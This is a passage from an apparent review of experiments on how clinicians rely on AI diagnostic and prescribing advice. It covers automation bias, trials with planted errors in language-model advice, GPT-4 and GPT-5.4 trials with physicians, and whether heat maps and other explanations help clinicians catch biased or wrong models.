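In 2025 Küper and colleagues found less compliance among 223 dermatologists who classified skin images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement. This summary comes from *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), whose own pilot study had very different results.

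The participants were 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, recruited through a paid survey panel that relied on self-reported professions. Each participant read 21 short vignettes with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, accepted or rejected the advice, and rated how much they trusted it. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each answer, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and gained or lost points.

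Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The rejections include 50 cases in which a participant with a 45-second limit recorded no decision. Without those cases, the figures are 52% and 13%.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, even though they gave these ratings before they received feedback. In one of the two sets of vignettes, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 when the first wrong recommendation appeared, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted it.

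Participants accepted 50% of the bad advice and 84% of the good advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who rejected all the advice. Their resistance to bad advice can't be calculated because they gave no answer before seeing the advice, and some of those who accepted bad advice would have made the same mistake alone.

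The two groups also faced different tasks. Dermatologists routinely diagnose skin lesions and quickly form their own impression. Most participants in the pilot were nurses judging a written diagnosis, which they could only accept or reject. In an earlier study that Choudhury and colleagues cite, intensive care clinicians often accepted only part of an AI's treatment advice or delayed acting. Nurses in the pilot who felt uneasy about a recommendation could do neither, which may be one reason low trust and acceptance went together.

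### Whether the source matters

Gaube and colleagues ran their labelling experiment in 2021 with radiologists and physicians with less radiology training. People wrote all the advice, but the experimenters attributed some of it to an AI. According to Sánchez, wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether or not it was attributed to an AI. A substantial share of each group repeatedly followed the wrong advice.

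This result is the clearest support for the ordinary advice-taking account, and it suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to accept plausible bad advice. Gaube's experiment tested only the effect of the label, because participants never saw the odd mistakes that a machine makes and a colleague would not. They also always received explicit advice, so the result is not evidence about omission errors like those of the breast-screening readers.

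### Whether experience protects

Several experiments compared clinicians with different levels of experience. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the comparison condition, then the figure for wrong advice. The comparison condition was correct advice in the mammogram study and unaided reading in the other two.

| Task and measure | Least experienced | Intermediate | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
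| Mammograms: graded correctly | 80% → 20% | 81% → 25% | 82% → 46% |
| Brain scans with a false AI finding: rated clear | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
| Eardrum images with a wrong suggestion: diagnosed correctly | 35% → 17% | 42% → 27% | 56% → 36% |

The brain scans come from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. False AI findings did not visibly change the share of scans that very experienced readers rated as clear, but each figure in that row is based on only 30 readings.

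The eardrum study is less encouraging, because experience gave only slight protection against wrong advice. The most experienced physicians finished with the highest accuracy, but they also started with the highest. Wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 20 points, compared with 18 for medical students and 15 for physicians with six to ten years' experience. Hedman and colleagues describe less experienced participants as more easily misled, based on the ratio of right answers lost to right answers kept. That ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced physicians and 1.2 for the least experienced, which means they gave up about 47% and 55%, respectively, of the right answers that wrong advice challenged.

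A small study of autism diagnosis reported the largest gap between fully trained clinicians and trainees. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians real case records, some with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees 0% of the time. Judging by the percentages in the paper, these figures appear to rest on six and four decisions respectively, so they are very weak evidence by themselves.

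Rosbach and colleagues measured how much pathology experts relied on an AI's estimates, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Average reliance was 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so an expert with more than 15 years' experience would score about 0.18 lower than one with less than five.

These results fit rational deference reasonably well, since people who are more accurate alone have less reason to follow a tool. They count against the claim that experts are no better protected than beginners, at least for commission errors. Omission errors may be different, since the breast-screening readers had long careers and still missed cancers that the software had not marked. In an editorial that Hall describes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser likewise observed that experienced readers handled false marks well but were misled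 when marks were missing. The reduced-attention account predicts roughly this pattern, but the breast-screening study had no novices for comparison.

### Time pressure

The pathology experiment, which used a ten-second on-screen countdown, remains the most direct test of time pressure. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of genetic test. The wrong advice came from the model's real mistakes, not from errors the researchers planted. The model was accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest, partly because many images came from collections it had not been trained on.

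The finding that time pressure made errors larger but no more frequent is based on few cases. Participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. After these switches, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Average reliance on the AI was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. With so few switches, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on how often errors occurred, and the comparison of error size is based on the same 38 cases.

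The experiment's 7% rate of automation bias is those 38 switches divided by all 560 assessments made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. When experts began with the right answer and then received wrong advice, they must therefore have switched more than 7% of the time. But some of those answers would probably have changed in the two weeks between rounds without any advice. Swedish participants abandoned 9% of their right answers within a single session even when the suggestion agreed with them. The pathology experts also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 29 cases.

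In the nurse-dominant pilot, participants accepted 51% of wrong recommendations in the set of vignettes with the 45-second limit and 49% in the set without it. The two sets contained different vignettes, so Choudhury and colleagues draw no conclusion about timing. These experimental conditions are not much like a crowded department. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in pathology comes from the volume of work, and that a countdown on each image may not reproduce it.

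### Why a planted error rate is not a forecast of harm

In the mammography experiment from Dratsch's group, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study with the same error rate, in which six radiologists read mammograms, half of which showed cancer. The researchers said the study showed the direction of the effect and did not estimate how often such bias occurs in real screening.

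The rate of loss is the last term of the earlier formula for final accuracy, split here to show the tool's error rate:

right answers lost = tool's error rate × clinician's unaided accuracy on those cases × (1 − resistance to wrong advice)

In the eardrum study this gives 14.3% × 41.4% × 54%, or 3.2% of all decisions. If participants behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, they would lose 6.7% of decisions, and with one that was wrong 2% of the time, about 0.4%. The experimenter chooses the tool's error rate, so the result partly depends on that choice.

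For rare diseases the difference is far larger. Figures from a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez cites imply that seven or eight women in every 1,000 have a cancer that appears at screening or before the next round. The table applies the sensitivities from the eye-tracking study to that study's test set and to an imaginary clinic. In the clinic, seven women in every 1,000 have such a cancer, and the software misses 20% of these cancers (an invented figure). The last column assumes that readers never find a cancer the software has missed.

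| Per 1,000 cases | Test set | Clinic, same behaviour | Clinic, complete deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the software misses | 233 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Of these, found by readers unaided | 166 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Of these, found by readers with the software | 91 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Lost because of the software | 75 | 0.45 | 1.0 |

If readers behaved in the clinic as they did on the test set, the software would cause them to miss about one cancer per 2,200 women screened. Applying the test-set figure directly to the clinic would give 75 missed cancers per 1,000 women, ten times the number who have cancer. The smaller loss is still serious in a programme that screens millions, and it has to be weighed against the cancers that readers find only because the software marks them.

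Correct advice also helped participants in the eardrum study. Based on the reported accuracies, they gained 16 points when the suggestion was right and lost 16 when it was wrong. If they kept treating the advice the same way and every error mattered equally, they would have benefited overall from any tool that was right more than half the time. With a 30% error rate, they would still have gained about six points.

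A harder problem than the arithmetic is that people adjust to the quality of the advice they get. If clinicians check less when a tool is seldom wrong, an experiment in which 30% of the advice is wrong could overestimate how well they would resist the errors of a tool that is wrong 2% of the time. Experiments could also overestimate the harm from wrong advice, because a tool's natural mistakes may fall on cases that clinicians also find hard and would more often have got wrong without it.

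One large trial, in which the AI's errors occurred naturally, found very little harm of this kind. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists changed from a correct diagnosis to the AI's incorrect one in 12 observations, or 0.2%. Their final diagnosis matched an incorrect AI diagnosis 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without the AI. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the harm almost eightfold.

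Planting errors at a realistic rate would settle the question of vigilance more directly, but at an error rate of 2%, each radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms to see the 12 wrong suggestions that Dratsch's participants saw in 40.

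## Experiments with language models as diagnostic advisers

A language model gives advice in paragraphs that present reasons for a conclusion, whereas most of the wrong advice in the experiments described so far was a category, a percentage or a mark on an image.

### Advice that argues

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) compare two models' answers to a question about a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. She has recovered from a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. Her next dose is due in two weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable and explained how to do it, with preventive drugs beforehand, a slower infusion and checks every 15 minutes. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, because guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction that severe. It also recommended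 referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The researchers present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one.

Both answers read like the work of a competent colleague. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked region, but a physician has no comparable way to check Gemini's answer. Its precautions are sensible in themselves, but the decision they support is wrong. To catch the mistake, a physician has to know the guidance or look it up, and then decide the case, which is most of the work the advice was meant to save. If people follow machines to save effort, they will probably follow this sort of advice more readily than a mark on a mammogram.

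A model's wording may also make its advice more persuasive. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. Coherent reasoning is a doubtful guide to whether a conclusion is right. In *AI CONSILIUM*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 3,040 second opinions on difficult published cases, and a language model graded them from 0 to 3. It gave 90.4% of the opinions the top grade for coherence, but 62.8% of its grades for the final conclusion were 0 or 1. The second figure is uncertain because the grader had agreed least with physicians' ratings on that criterion.

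Written advice can also look complete when it isn't, because a plan that leaves out a blood test reads as smoothly as one that includes it. When Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical search tools, more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. A physician who assumes an incomplete plan is complete will make an omission error, as the breast-screening readers did when they missed unmarked cancers.

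### The GPT-4 trials

The best-known trial of a language-model adviser, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), took place at the end of 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. For each case, the physicians wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked these answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

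The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the GPT-4 group scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). Access to GPT-4 thus brought little measurable improvement, even though GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% when the researchers ran the cases through it three times.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had not known how to question the model. The researchers had refined their instructions to it over several rounds, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used ChatGPT at most once. The trial could not test this explanation, because every physician in the GPT-4 group worked without training or a prepared prompt. Physicians who already used ChatGPT more than monthly gained 5 points, but the confidence interval ran from −7 to 16.

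The scoring may also explain some of the gap, because it gave points for each correct finding listed for or against each diagnosis. A model fills in every box, whereas a physician under time pressure may stop writing once the answer seems clear. Part of the 92% could therefore reflect how completely the model filled in the form. On the final diagnosis alone, physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, although the interval (0.9 to 4.0) is also consistent with no effect.

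The group's next trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians how they would manage patients rather than diagnose them. It again used GPT-4, with five cases and open-ended questions. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to the model raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. Physicians with GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

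The two trials do not establish that language models help with treatment but not with diagnosis. Their intervals overlap, and the two effects were measured so imprecisely that the 4.5-point difference between them could easily be chance.

A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025 but could pool only two for overall scores on diagnosis and management. The combined gain was 4.88 points, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.12. Putting the results of Goh's two trials into the standard random-effects formula gives exactly those numbers, so the estimate appears to come from the same two trials and adds little to them. Two studies are also too few to predict the result of a new one with any precision, and the meta-analysis's predicted range ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of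 41.

Unlike the previous two trials, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) recorded what physicians thought before they consulted the model. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient who had felt tired and breathless after a walk, answered four multiple-choice questions, and could revise each answer after advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male actor, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female actor. These gains equal between a third and a half of the marks the physicians had first missed, which is evidence against the idea that physicians stick to their first answer whatever a computer tells them.

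The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with the model. GPT-4 also received a written summary that described a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing, which some of the physicians had missed, though the researchers doubt that this mattered. More seriously, the study revealed little about whether physicians resist wrong advice. Much of the improvement came on a question where only 12% had at first chosen the correct answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. By May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days for the same patient. On their own, 62% of the physicians had made the same mistake, which such advice would have confirmed.

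### Physicians with GPT-5.4

Wu and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2025 as a safety test of models working alone. The revised version adds a randomised trial from April 2026, which used GPT-5.4 and is the best evidence so far on a recent model. The cases came from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Specialists and other physicians had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan's score combined how many of its recommendations were appropriate with how many of the needed actions it included, and dangerous errors carried the most weight.

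Each of 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, those resources plus a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked, including commercial medical AI products, for the last two. The order varied between physicians.

Physicians scored higher with access to AI under both arrangements, but the improvement was modest, and they still scored below the leading models working alone.

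One reason is that many physicians barely used the AI assistant. AI was available for 404 of the 606 plans, and physicians sent the supplied assistant at least one message for 222. Twenty-nine of the 101 physicians never wrote to it, although some may have preferred another product. When physicians did use it, they averaged 1.8 messages, and those who sent more did no better. Plans written with AI were better than plans written without it, by more than the comparison based on random assignment would suggest. But physicians chose when to use AI, so their skill or the difficulty of the case could explain the difference.

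The physicians also left out good advice. The transcripts contain many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that the physicians didn't include in their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if physicians had added everything the assistant suggested, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's answers. So the physicians must have contributed useful things that the model missed.

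But the size of that hypothetical gain depends on the scoring. Nearly every model lost more points for missing actions than for bad ones, so merging two lists will usually raise the score. In a clinic, each extra test costs money and takes time, but the raters considered only medical harm to the patient. Many of the missing items concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician may do without writing down. It is also unclear from the omissions whether physicians had considered a suggestion and rejected it or had skimmed past it.

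### How much of the model's advantage reaches the physician

Two other experiments allow a comparison with the model alone. *From Tool to Teammate*, which began as a response to Goh's diagnostic result, tested a customised GPT-4 meant to work through a case with the clinician. Among the 70 clinicians in the study, those with conventional resources scored 75%. Those with the model scored 85% when its opinion came before their own and 82% when it came after. The model alone scored 90%.

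The other is the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, whose adviser ran on Llama-4 Scout. Their counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 110 errors with its help and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with the model than without it.

| Trial | Model | Physicians without it | Physicians with it | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
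|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% | 47% to 67% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with document search | 71% | 83% | 88% | 71% |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because the tasks and scoring differ, but the last column suggests that physicians got little of the model's advantage when they had to decide what to ask it, and much more when the system gave them a complete answer or led them through the case. The GPT-5.4 trial fits this pattern, since physicians using a far better model through an ordinary chat window gained only modestly.

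Chat logs from the chest-pain study show how this could happen. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others asked whether a particular drug was contraindicated or why the model had left a drug out. Answers to such narrow questions are unlikely to bring up a diagnosis that the physician has not considered.

Gains have been larger where physicians lacked knowledge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR on about 154,000 real and synthetic cases. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases using either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. Seventy-six finished, and RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Few doctors have seen most rare diseases, so the result supports Sánchez's suggestion that advice helps most when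 it fills a gap in knowledge. But the trial measured accuracy on rare diseases, and a tool that always proposes a rare disease can do well on such cases. Most patients in an ordinary clinic have common conditions, so the same suggestions could lead to needless tests.

In a separate analysis, the researchers ran RaDaR on the records of 113 patients with rare diseases, visit by visit. For 61% of the patients, it listed the eventual diagnosis before any doctor had recorded suspecting it. The average lead across the whole group was 1.87 months. A patient could have benefited from this lead only if the doctor had picked the right disease from a list of up to ten and acted on it.

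Physicians still leave many of their mistakes uncorrected when a specialised system advises them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who reviewed the suggestions of a purpose-built diagnostic agent corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses. Chanda's physicians corrected 51% of theirs.

### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

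All these trials used the model's output unaltered. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the output. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

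Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. They could consult or ignore the recommendations, and could also use conventional references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. Three graders, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

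Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the physician's top diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect performance on the other three, the whole loss fell on the altered cases, where the top diagnosis would have been right between 54% and 62% of the time. If physicians had always followed the advice, that figure would have been near zero. They therefore seem to have reached the right diagnosis in more than half the cases where the advice was wrong, although the errors still lowered their accuracy there by roughly 30 to 37 percentage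 points. This calculation would overstate the loss on those cases if physicians who caught an error also became suspicious of good advice.

The result is a reason not to rely on training alone. It does not show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have lost more.

### Automation bias or wrong information

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. Physicians reason from the information they have, and if half of it is false, their conclusions will suffer. A mistaken note from a colleague or an error in a textbook could mislead them in the same way.

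The trial does not resolve this, because both groups received their advice from ChatGPT-4o. Resolving it would require a third group that receives the same false recommendations from a human source, such as a consultant's written opinion, and is equally free to ignore them. If that group also lost about 14 points, there would be no reason to attribute the loss to automation. A smaller loss would mean that physicians defer to the machine in particular. Gaube's experiment supports the objectors' view, because wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as human or AI. But people had written all of that advice, and it concerned images, so the question remains open for text written by a language model.

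Defenders of the term "automation bias" could reply that it means failing to check, and that physicians may also fail to check their colleagues' advice. This is a fair reading of the definition, but testing it requires a record of what the physicians looked up. A physician who opened three references and still reached the wrong diagnosis was not using the model as a substitute for checking.

The dispute matters in practice because the two explanations call for different remedies, even though the harm to the patient is the same. If the problem is that physicians defer to machines, it makes sense to warn them about AI and teach them its weaknesses. If wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source, hospitals would do better to make the advice more accurate and easier to verify.

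Qazi's trial had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether physicians were worse off than they would have been without the model. *Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of an article by Rodman and Zwaan, recommends judging a language model by whether clinician and model together do better than human reasoning alone. Qazi's group included a baseline without the model in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, the 58 participating physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources.

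Physicians whose advice was wrong half the time scored 73%, far above the 43% that similar physicians scored without a model in an earlier trial. The comparison is loose, because physicians with good advice also scored higher in the later trial (85% against 71%), which suggests that its cases were easier or its participants stronger. Still, the planted errors may have removed only part of the model's benefit, without making physicians worse than they would have been unaided.

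*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o listened and generated possible diagnoses, which the physician could see only in randomly chosen consultations. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if it was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. Without the hidden condition, the whole 55.8% could have been mistaken for an effect of seeing the advice.

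Without the hidden condition, all of the 55.8% would have looked like deference. About 70% of it would probably have occurred anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Physicians and the assistant likely made the same errors partly because the assistant had only the conversation to work from. If a physician never asked about a swollen leg, neither could take it into account, and both might reach the same wrong diagnosis. Invented errors like those in Qazi's trial should coincide with a physician's own mistakes less often, so more of the agreement with them would be real influence.

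Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the physician's three diagnoses was correct from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately hard, physicians without the assistant could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

### When the model is seldom wrong

In the part of Qazi's experiment where the researchers deliberately introduced errors, half the advice given to physicians was wrong. Current models make fewer mistakes than that, but they vary widely. In Wu's tests, following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

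The formula for final accuracy shows what happens as errors become rarer. Suppose a physician is right in 700 of 1,000 cases unaided, adopts correct advice and resists wrong advice at a rate of 65% each (close to what Chanda and colleagues measured), and makes errors unrelated to the model's.

| Model's error rate | Physician's errors corrected | Correct advice ignored | Right answers lost to wrong advice | Physician with model, correct | Model alone, correct |
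|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 156 | 84 | 49 | 807 | 800 |
| 5% | 185 | 100 | 12 | 873 | 950 |
| 2% | 191 | 103 | 5 | 886 | 980 |

With the weakest model, the physician's judgement slightly improves on the model's. With the strongest, the physician loses five right answers by following bad advice and misses 103 corrections by ignoring good advice. Under-reliance then causes far more errors than over-reliance, although planted-error experiments are designed to detect over-reliance. The recommendations that physicians left out of their plans in the GPT-5.4 trial are an example of good advice lost to under-reliance.

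Physicians' behaviour would change with the model's error rate. A physician who consults the model on 20 cases a week would meet four errors a week at a 20% error rate, but only one every two and a half weeks at 2%. The physician would then get little practice at noticing errors and, on the reduced-attention account, would be more likely to miss each one. In the bottom row, a physician who lost all resistance to wrong advice would give up 14 right answers instead of five. On a simple count, the benefit would far outweigh those nine extra errors if the same trust led the physician to accept even a tenth more of the correct advice.

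Counting errors ignores how serious each one is, and the remaining errors may be hard to anticipate. When Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the recommendations, every model performed worse. A physician who has seen a model handle one case well cannot be sure that it will handle the next one well, even if the two are clinically equivalent.

The table's assumption that the model's errors are unrelated to physicians' errors also matters. If a strong model fails mainly on cases that physicians also get wrong, their review will help few patients. The GPT-5.4 trial gives some reason to think the model and physicians make different errors, since the physicians' plans included appropriate actions that the model had omitted. But the trial did not test whether the same physicians would have noticed a dangerous recommendation.

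## Experiments on opacity: explanations, citations and stated confidence

A strong model rarely makes errors, so physicians get little practice at noticing them. One proposed remedy is for the tool to show more than its answer, so that errors are easier to see.

Software that flags the breathless man with heart failure for a possible pulmonary embolism can be "transparent" in three ways. It can show how it computed the flag, by listing his fast pulse and recent surgery as the inputs that raised his score most. It can cite evidence, such as a guideline passage on when to suspect a clot. It can also state its confidence as a probability. A tool can do one of these without the others. For example, it may cite a sound guideline that played no part in its calculation. Even a tool that shows its whole calculation can be wrong.

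Hildt repeats Jenna Burrell's distinction between three causes of opacity. A company may keep its method secret, users may lack the training to follow it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. Publishing the method addresses secrecy, and teaching users helps with lack of training. Neither helps clinicians much when their tool is a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and research on explanations mostly concerns such tools.

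The usual argument for transparency is that a clinician who can see the basis of advice will catch its errors. It needs four premises:

1. What the tool displays matches what produced the advice.
2. Clinicians look at it.
3. Wrong advice looks different from right advice once its basis is visible.
4. Clinicians then reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice.

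### Whether an explanation matches the model

Some tools need no separate explanation. If a score adds two points for recent surgery and one for a fast pulse, anyone can redo the sum and see how it produced the output. A neural network's calculations are too complex to follow this way, so developers apply a second method to the finished model to explain its output.

Heat maps typically colour the parts of an image that software estimates contributed most to the model's output. A feature list gives similar estimates for entries such as age and blood pressure. One widely used method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. The clinician sees the weights in that formula. But the formula only approximates the model, and only for similar cases, so Hildt warns that it may misrepresent how the model works.

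Hildt describes a study in which Shad and colleagues used three neural networks to sort brain scans by severity of dementia. All three were more than 82% accurate, yet LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have approximated some of them badly, and a neurologist looking at one of the maps could not tell which.

Even an accurate heat map shows only where the important part of the image is. A bright patch over the base of a lung would fit pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or an irrelevant mark on the film. The clinician has to supply the reason, and may well supply one that makes the advice look sensible. A language model can give written reasons, but it generates them as text, just as it generates the answer, so they are not a record of its calculation.

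### Biased models with and without heat maps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. In 13 American states, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two vignettes without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

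Malcom and Smith's university news article, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The heat maps explaining its predictions highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density, which is common at that age. Someone who knew how to read the heat maps could therefore have recognised the error.

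The clinicians' unaided accuracy across the three diagnoses was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps improved performance by 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 points with the biased one. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped far more with the biased model. The interval around the 2.3 points runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the benefit could be zero. The upper limit is nearly two-thirds of the harm the biased model caused, so the heat maps may have undone part of that harm, but the trial rules out that they undid all of it.

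Given the trial's estimates, a tool without heat maps would still improve average accuracy if fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way.

Jabbour's interpretation is that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A hospital doctor knows what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray but has rarely had to identify a faulty algorithm. Wrong advice may therefore look different from right advice, as the argument for transparency requires, but only to people with a skill that most clinicians never learned. A developer who repeatedly saw heat maps highlight bone would probably suspect a fault. This is a good reason to use heat maps for testing a tool before release, but not for catching its errors at the bedside.

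Other evidence on heat maps is mostly weak. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in a fixed order. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and it might have come from looking at the scan again, because the heat map came last.

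Two more of the eight studies measured opinions, which don't show whether anyone caught more errors. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. In an experiment with 118 non-experts, participants found counterfactual images easier to understand, more trustworthy and more satisfying than two other kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images show how a scan would have to differ for the model to change its answer.

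### Explained prescribing advice in intensive care

Doctors who treat sepsis must decide how much intravenous fluid and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. Nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both for 16 written cases. For each case, the doctors saw either no advice, what their peers had prescribed, an AI system's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the patient data that had most influenced the system.

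Unexplained AI advice moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors without advice prescribed for the same patients, and explained advice moved it by 85 ml an hour. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with or without the explanation. The doctors spent about as long on each case in both conditions (79 and 83 seconds), so there is little sign that they studied the explanation's list of variables closely. Some commented that these variables made no physiological sense.

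This experiment has no correct dose to compare against, so it measures influence rather than safety. The same research group addressed safety by making some of the advice plainly dangerous. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed for six patients. After each prescription, a screen displayed recommended doses, supposedly from an AI, with four kinds of explanation, including a list of influential data, the predicted change in the risk of death, and similar patients from the system's training data. The doctors could then revise their doses, and said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to administer it.

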